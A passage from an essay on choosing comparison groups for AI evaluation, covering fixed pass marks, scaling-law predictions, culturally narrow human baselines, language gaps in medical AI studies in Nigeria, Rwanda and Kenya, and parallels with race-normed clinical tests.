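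Disagreement between the language models' estimates for the world gives some idea of the uncertainty. On ICAR, the average gap between a model's estimates and the test-takers' actual success rates ranged from 17 to 34 points. On a small set of TIMSS estimates, the gap was about 9 points for DeepSeek's model and 43 to 45 points for the other four. Some gap is expected because the world should differ from the test-takers, but estimates this far apart can't all be accurate.

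For now, it would be safer to report the success rates of the people who took each test and describe who they were. Romero and colleagues' estimates for ICAR may be good enough for comparing similar samples. Before anyone uses the method to estimate success rates for the world population, it should at least be more accurate than an ordinary regression equation fitted to the same data. Crawford and colleagues made a similar comparison between clinicians' estimates of IQ and those from a regression equation, and found the equation more accurate.

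### No population at all

A hospital considering an AI system to calculate drug doses needs to know how often the system will get a dose wrong, not whether it outranks 60% or 90% of adults. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that percentiles on their ten faculties are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind launched in November 2026, applies a fixed standard to easy questions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four similar items. To pass a family, a model must get all four right across repeated attempts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.6% on the stricter measure.

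The stricter measure matters for work with many steps. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and 23 in a row less than half the time. The same reasoning can be turned around to set a pass mark:

Accuracy needed per step = (success rate needed for the whole job)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

A job with 20 steps that must succeed 95% of the time needs an accuracy of 99.7% per step. This pass mark depends only on the job, so it would stay the same if people became better or worse at the work.

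Many fixed standards have no such derivation. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines levels of AI by numerical thresholds. The lowest level requires at least 95% success on scripted office routines. The next requires, among other things, at least 50% on tasks of limited scope and at least 60% success with three or more tools when conditions change slightly. Anyone can check whether a system meets these thresholds, which is an advantage over "the well-educated adult" as a standard. But 60% might be enough for drafting emails and far too low for paying invoices. The paper presents its numbers as defaults that particular fields can tighten, and most fields would have to tighten them.

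Other pass marks involve an implicit comparison with a population. The top AP grade that Hendrycks and colleagues require is formally a fixed standard, but knowing that roughly the top fifth of test-takers reach it makes it easier to judge how demanding it is.

A fixed standard also can't support a claim about people unless someone tests people too. Rojas gives no human scores for Humanity's First Exam. An adult who answered 544 easy questions several times would surely make some careless mistakes, so we can't conclude from the results that the best models are less reliable than a person.

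Comparing an AI system with people, rather than only with a fixed standard, matters when the alternative to the system is a person who also makes mistakes. A self-driving car that fails a standard of no serious crashes may still be safer than the driver it replaces. Morris and colleagues would compare the car with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative and a comparison with an unaided driver would overstate the car's relative safety. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI system. This is better for measuring ability, but the test may not match the conditions in which either the people or the system would work.

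### Other models

Developers constantly compare new models with older ones, and a leaderboard is in effect a set of norms drawn from models. Such norms are easy to produce and useful for choosing between products. But Romero and colleagues reject them as a basis for measuring ability, because AI improves so quickly that a population of models is "very volatile".

The performance of leading AI models changes much faster than clinical norms do. At 0.3 points a year, the Flynn effect takes 50 years to raise the average IQ by one standard deviation. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, which makes them about ten times longer in a year. An unchanged model that once matched the best available would have a tenth of the leader's time horizon a year later. On ARC-AGI-3, a score of 10% would have beaten every leading model in March 2026 but been far behind the leaders by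 November.

It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be. Suppose a model beats six of its ten rivals, and the developer of one losing model then releases ten slight variants that also lose. The first model now beats 16 of 20 rivals and has risen from the 60th percentile to the 80th. Test publishers don't have this problem with human norms, because people can't be copied.

An evaluator would learn more by comparing a model's score with the score expected from how its developer built it. This expected score is the closest AI counterpart to a premorbid estimate. The evaluator could predict it from the computing power used to train the model and the scores of smaller models built the same way, then check whether the actual score is higher or lower.

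Researchers already make such predictions, mainly so that developers can forecast what an expensive model will do before they pay for it. The curves they fit often have this form:

−ln(*p*) = *E* + *A* / *C*<sup>*α*</sup>

Here *p* is the share of tasks the model passes, and *C* is the computing power used in training. *A* and *α* determine how quickly failures decline as computing power grows, and *E* is the part of the failures that more computing power never removes. The researcher estimates *A*, *α* and *E* from smaller models.

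Suppose *E* is 0.1, *A* is 1.2 and *α* is 0.3. A small model with *C* = 1 passes 27% of tasks. For a model with 100 times the computing power, the right-hand side falls from 1.3 to about 0.4, and the predicted pass rate rises to 67%.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested the accuracy of such predictions by withholding the score of the model trained with the most compute and predicting it from models trained with less. The predictions were reliable when the largest of those models used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Below that, the errors grew and the fitted curve was unreliable.

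Within that range, the typical error settled at about 10% of −ln(*p*), whether the model got one attempt at each task or 100. For the model in the example, an error of that size would put the actual pass rate between about 64% and 69%. For a prediction of 5%, the range would be about 4% to 7%, which covers fewer points but is wider relative to the score. When the model got 10,000 attempts at each task, the errors were much larger, and the smaller models had to be closer in size to the target.

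These errors look small beside those of premorbid estimates, but a scaling curve has to predict for a model larger than any it was fitted to, whereas a premorbid equation usually predicts for someone within the range of the people it was fitted to. The accuracy figures also cover only one set of models on one benchmark.

If the larger model in the example passed only 55% of tasks, the shortfall could come from a problem in training or from poor testing, such as unclear instructions, too few tools or too little room to answer. Evaluators should rule out poor testing first, because its effect can be large, as it was when Martínez changed GPT-4's instructions on the bar exam.

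If the model passed 80%, the most worrying explanation would be that it had seen the answers in training. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes inflate their results by training on material very similar or identical to the tests. They recommend rewording the questions or writing new ones of the same kind. If the surplus disappears on the new questions, leaked answers probably caused it, but if it remains, the developer may have found a better way to train models.

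Predictions will also go out of date quickly. The original NART formula took decades to become outdated, but a scaling curve could become just as misleading within months if developers improve their data or methods, because every new model would then score higher than predicted. Evaluators would have to refit the curve with each new generation of models, and outsiders often couldn't, because leading companies seldom disclose how much computing power they used.

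Even a perfect prediction would only show whether a model performed as expected. If the curve predicts 67% and the model scores 67%, there is no sign of a fault or of leaked answers, but the model still fails a third of the tasks. Deciding whether that is good enough for a job requires a fixed standard or a comparison with the people who do the job now.

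## How a comparison group can make judgments of AI unfair

In the NFL settlement, race norms compared Black players with a lower-scoring group, and some players lost payments as a result. A badly chosen comparison group can also distort how people judge an AI system. Developers may treat a narrow group as if it represented all of humanity, accept worse performance for some users because local professionals also score lower, or pick whichever group suits their interests. Researchers have some evidence on each problem, but they have not tested the parallel with race norms, which is an inference from two separate literatures.

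### A narrow group in place of humanity

Psychologists made this mistake long before AI developers did. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) showed that behavioral scientists routinely make broad claims about human psychology after studying only people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They reviewed experiments and found that results vary substantially between populations. According to a Cognition and Culture web post of the same name about the paper, people from WEIRD societies make up as much as 80% of study participants but only 12% of the world's population. With those percentages, someone in a WEIRD society is about 29 times as likely to take part in a study as someone elsewhere.

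Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that the imbalance does harm, but they doubt that all the reported differences are fundamental. In economic games, for example, people in different places may understand the situation differently. Similarly, people might score low on an AI benchmark because the kind of test is unfamiliar to them. Whether the differences are fundamental or come from how people understand the test, an American average would be a poor guide to how people elsewhere would score.

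Computing researchers also study mostly Western populations. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) cites reviews of two major conferences. Western populations were the focus of 73% of papers at CHI, which covers how people use computers, and 84% at FAccT, which covers fairness in computing.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, object to claims, including some in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, that language models perform at a "human" level when nobody says which humans. They asked an OpenAI model questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion, trust and politics, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance from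 the United States, people's answers tended to resemble the model's less as that distance increased (a correlation of −0.70).

The researchers also asked the model which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD countries more often pair hair with beard, because they are the same kind of thing. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. The model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Neither pairing is wrong, so a benchmark that accepted only one would partly measure how closely a model resembles a particular population.

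These results show that "human" is too vague a description of a comparison group, at least where culture affects the answers. They concern values and habits of thought, so they don't show that programmers in Ethiopia would do better or worse than American ones on a coding test.

Adding participants from a few more countries may not fix the problem. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, compared GPT-3.5's answers to 47 survey questions with those of people in 64 countries and territories, and examined each part of the WEIRD label separately. National income best predicted how closely the model's answers matched a population's. Being Western also had an effect, but schooling, industry and democracy had no significant effect of their own. The model represented East Asia and Russia fairly well. A developer who added Japanese and Korean participants to an American baseline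 might therefore still miss the people who differ most, many of whom live in poorer countries.

When Qi and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer as an average person from a named country, the fit improved only slightly. Language models also made large errors when Romero and colleagues used them to estimate success rates in other countries. Both results are reasons to be wary of using language models in place of human participants. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found a pattern similar to Qi's when they compared a multilingual model's moral judgments with survey data. The judgments fitted WEIRD countries best, even though the researchers questioned the model in several languages.

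A benchmark's questions can also favor one population before anyone recruits people for a human baseline. Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*, describe an analysis of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. In that analysis, 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of those that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% focused on North America or Europe.

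Suppose two equally educated groups of people take the same test. On the culturally sensitive 28% of questions, one group gets 80% right and the other 50%. Both groups get 70% of the remaining questions right. Their total scores are about 73% and 64%, so a model that scores 70% is below human level compared with the first group and above it compared with the second.

Translating the questions doesn't remove this bias. Some researchers have instead written tests for a particular country, such as an Italian one with 10,000 questions from public exams. Vintar and colleagues point out that such tests give more detail about a model's performance in one language but typically can't be used to compare its performance across languages. Similarly, local clinical norms fit one population well but make it harder to compare patients from different populations.

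A comparison with a narrow sample becomes unfair when someone calls the sample "humans" and uses the result to justify a product for people whom neither the questions nor the baseline represented. A narrow sample is not unfair in itself. METR mostly times professionals from leading universities, but it says so, which lets readers judge what its results mean.

### A lower bar for some users

Separate baselines for different languages or places are the closest parallel to race norms. Suppose, as another invented example, that a medical AI system answers 90% of questions correctly in one language and 70% in another. Local clinicians score 88% and 68%:

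| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| System's score | 90% | 70% |
| Local clinicians' average | 88% | 68% |
| System's lead | 2 points | 2 points |
| System's wrong answers per 1,000 | 100 | 300 |

The developer could truthfully report that the system beats local clinicians in both languages. If clinicians' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points in each language, the system's T-score is 52 in both. But people who use the second language get three times as many wrong answers.

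As in race norming, measuring each score against its own group's average removes the difference between the groups. The US Employment Service's adjustment helped lower-scoring applicants get jobs, but this one helps the developer and does nothing for the patients who get the worse answers.

Separate baselines would be justified if the 20-point gap came from the test itself. The system and the clinicians both score 20 points lower in the second language, perhaps because a poor translation made the questions harder. Giving both versions to bilingual clinicians would help settle this. If they also scored 20 points lower in the second language, the questions in that version would probably be harder. If they did equally well in both, the system's lower score would more likely reflect a real difference in the advice patients receive.

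Real gaps between languages can be even larger. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matched questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well two months into a six-month treatment asks whether to stop. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigeria's national guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. Five small models that can run offline averaged 1.57 in English but −0.03 in Hausa.

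The first rater flagged 5% of the small models' English answers as harmful and 38% of their Hausa answers. The Hausa figure fell to 25% after the researchers settled a disagreement by counting unintelligible answers as harmful only in an emergency. Some models answered in the wrong language, including Swahili. The two models with extra medical training did no better in Hausa than the others.

A larger commercial model's score fell only from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa, and Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the problem is the small models, not Hausa. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Many of the larger model's calls failed, and the published averages imply that its scores come from only four tuberculosis questions in each language. The small models averaged about 1.60 in English and 0.05 in Hausa on those questions. That contrast is large, but four answers are too few to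 show how well a model handles medicine in Hausa.

The study had no human baseline, which was an advantage here. National guidelines set the same standard in both languages, so the drop is visible regardless of how well local clinicians would have done.

A study in Rwanda that included a human baseline and tested two languages had much more encouraging results. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers. Experts rated answers to about 500 of them on 11 criteria, each scored out of 5. Every model outperformed the Rwandan doctors and nurses who answered the same questions, and Google's Gemini-2 beat the doctors by an average of 0.83 points. Scores were 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda, the national language, than in English, but the models still beat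 the clinicians.

That small drop excludes the worst failure, because the researchers left out Meditron, one of the five models, after it gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. The experts also rated different questions in the two languages, which makes the 0.15 figure less exact. The models' lead may be partly due to style, since the clinicians wrote shorter answers and lost points for leaving things out. Even so, the language gap for the other four models was small compared with Gemini-2's lead over the clinicians, so this case is much less troubling than the invented one.

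A model can also apply a lower standard by treating some of its users as not covered by a protection. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models could tell norms that bind everyone, such as the ban on torture, from local customs, such as not standing chopsticks upright in rice. When the models had to label each norm, GPT-4.1 called 70% of the universal norms culture-specific. When they were asked about one country at a time, none of the models made that mistake often, but some linked nearly a third of local customs to the wrong country. The wording of the task therefore explains much of the 70% figure, but the figure is still a reason not to assume that more cultural adaptation always makes a system fairer.

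### The care people would otherwise get

Defenders of local baselines can argue that if an AI tool improves on the care patients actually receive, rejecting it because doctors elsewhere do better would leave those patients worse off, since they can't choose an ideal doctor instead. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Morris and colleagues make a similar argument about self-driving cars, saying a car should be compared with its realistic alternative.

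In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested a tool in this way at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of the care is provided by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The researchers compared clinicians with and without it across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

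Those percentages say nothing about how common errors remained. The paper also reports that about 14 visits with the tool prevented one treatment error, which is a reduction of 7.2 percentage points. If 7.2 points is 12.7% of the original rate (the unrounded figure), then:

Error rate without the tool = 7.2 / 0.127 = about 57%

Error rate with the tool = 57 − 7 = about 50%

The doctors therefore found treatment errors in about half of visits even with the tool. Not all of these errors were dangerous, since a missing follow-up plan could count as one, and two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. But "13% fewer errors" and "errors in half of visits" would give readers very different impressions of the same result.

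*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial at Penda that examined outcomes for 9,347 patients. Reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

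Even the direction of that result depends on the comparison. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. Neither difference was significant. The adjustment could matter because the two groups were spread very differently across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the group with the tool and only 24 in the other. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures and notes that it was not significant, but doesn't mention the raw rate. A co-author told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

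Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They also suggest that Penda's high standards left less room for improvement than at a typical clinic. The same tool might therefore look more useful at a clinic with lower standards.

The main weakness of using existing care as the standard is that it can't show whether a tool is good enough or whether its developer should do more. It is still the right comparison for deciding whether to introduce the tool now. In the invented example, a hospital might reasonably use the system in both languages, but the developer should still try to close the 20-point gap. Local clinicians may score lower because they lack training, time or colleagues to consult. A standard based on their scores treats those shortages as normal, much as race norms can treat the effects of poor schooling as normal. The comparison with race norms is an inference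 from how both kinds of norms work.

Existing care can also improve without AI. Korom and colleagues report that Penda introduced simple computer reminders in 2019 and 2020, alongside other efforts to improve care. Within a year, clinicians' adherence to national guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%. An AI tool would have looked much better compared with Penda's care before those changes than after. For Hausa speakers who rely on a small model, the realistic alternative might be a larger model and a reliable internet connection.

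The Rwandan study compared the models with a higher standard than existing care. Its doctors and nurses gave the kind of answers that health workers might receive from a hypothetical advice service. The models' advantage over the help those workers actually have could be larger than the study suggests, if the workers follow the models' advice and it helps their patients.

### When an interested party picks the group

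Even with accurate comparisons, a company can choose a human group that suits its interests. Comparing its AI system with people who do badly helps sell the system, and comparing it with the best experts helps play down its dangers or its effect on jobs.

Suppose a system has five reasonable comparison groups, whose averages differ by chance with a standard deviation half that of individual scores. The system's score equals the average across all the groups. The weakest group's average will typically be about 0.58 standard deviations of individual scores below that. A developer who picks this group after seeing the results can report that the system is at about the 72nd percentile, whereas picking the strongest group would put it at about the 28th.

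GPT-4's bar exam percentile varied even more depending on the comparison group, though there is no evidence that OpenAI deliberately chose the weakest group. The NFL, which had to pay the players' claims, helped write the guide that recommended race norms.

The incentive to choose an elite group matters most when a system could be dangerous. A model might know much less than leading biologists and still help an untrained person do something harmful. Measuring that risk would require comparing untrained people with and without the model. Saying only that the model performs "below expert level" would be true, but it could mislead the public by reassuring them. This is an inference about incentives and doesn't show that any particular company has done this.

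The Penda studies show how hard it can be to separate research from commercial interests. In the first, OpenAI selected the doctors who rated the visits, and it also took part in the analysis and reporting. The doctors didn't know which clinicians had the tool, which limits how much their selection could have favored it. OpenAI's announcement gives the 16% and 13% reductions, which are relative to clinicians without the tool. Medical results are commonly reported this way, but it leaves out the figure of about one visit in two.

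Funders can also have a stake. The Gates Foundation paid for the randomized trial at Penda and the study in Rwanda. The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty organization, reports that in January 2026 the foundation announced a $50 million joint investment with OpenAI to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda. The Penda trial still reported no significant benefit to patients, so an interested funder doesn't guarantee a favorable result.

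Some claims leave the comparison group vague. In a medical journal, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued that AI already matches or exceeds doctors on several core tasks, and may soon provide better care alone than doctors do with its help. The strength of this claim depends heavily on which doctors they mean, because a rural clinical officer and a specialist at a teaching hospital set very different standards. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* urges caution because medicine has long measured the steps in care that are supposed to lead to good outcomes. In the Penda trial, better-rated treatment plans did not produce a detectable benefit for patients, which supports that caution.

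A company with an interest in a result can still make sound arguments about it. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a study in which general-purpose models beat specialist medical tools on popular benchmarks. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the specialist tools, replied that the benchmarks were unreliable, partly because the questions may have been in the models' training data. The company would have had less reason to complain if its tool had won, but leaked questions are a real problem and outsiders can check for them.

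### Where the parallel with race norms fails

Clinicians adjust norms largely to find out what a patient has lost. An AI model has no earlier, healthy state. If a new version scores lower than the old one, the developer may have made a mistake, but can put the old version back into use. The argument that a low score may be normal for a particular person therefore doesn't apply to models. If a system answers 70% of medical questions correctly in one language, the fact that it was trained on less text in that language doesn't justify a more lenient standard.

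A model also has no claim to fair treatment. Race norms are controversial partly because clinics and courts owe fair treatment to the person who takes the test. If a benchmark underrates a model, its developer may lose sales and some people may miss out on a useful tool.

A bad comparison usually harms people other than those being tested. Patients may get wrong answers, workers may lose their jobs because an employer compared a system with an unusually weak group, and people may be harmed because the benchmark left out their language or country. Former football players could ask for their own tests to be rescored, but a Hausa speaker who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot has no score to appeal and may never learn that the system works better in English.

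A claim about what an AI system can do is also easier to test directly than a diagnosis. A clinician uses test scores to infer an illness that is hard to observe, and can't test a patient hundreds of times without tiring them or letting them learn the answers. An evaluator can give a model thousands of fresh questions in every language it is supposed to support. The model may still perform differently on real tasks, but the evaluator has much less reason to guess what it can do.

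Race in clinical norms is a proxy for causes that nobody has measured well, such as the quality of a person's schooling. Language is different, because understanding and answering in Hausa is part of the job when the user speaks Hausa. Evaluators should therefore test each language separately, which is not a form of race-norming. Publishing scores of 90% in one language and 70% in another makes the gap obvious. The gap is hidden only when the developer instead reports that the model beat a different group of clinicians by two points in each language.
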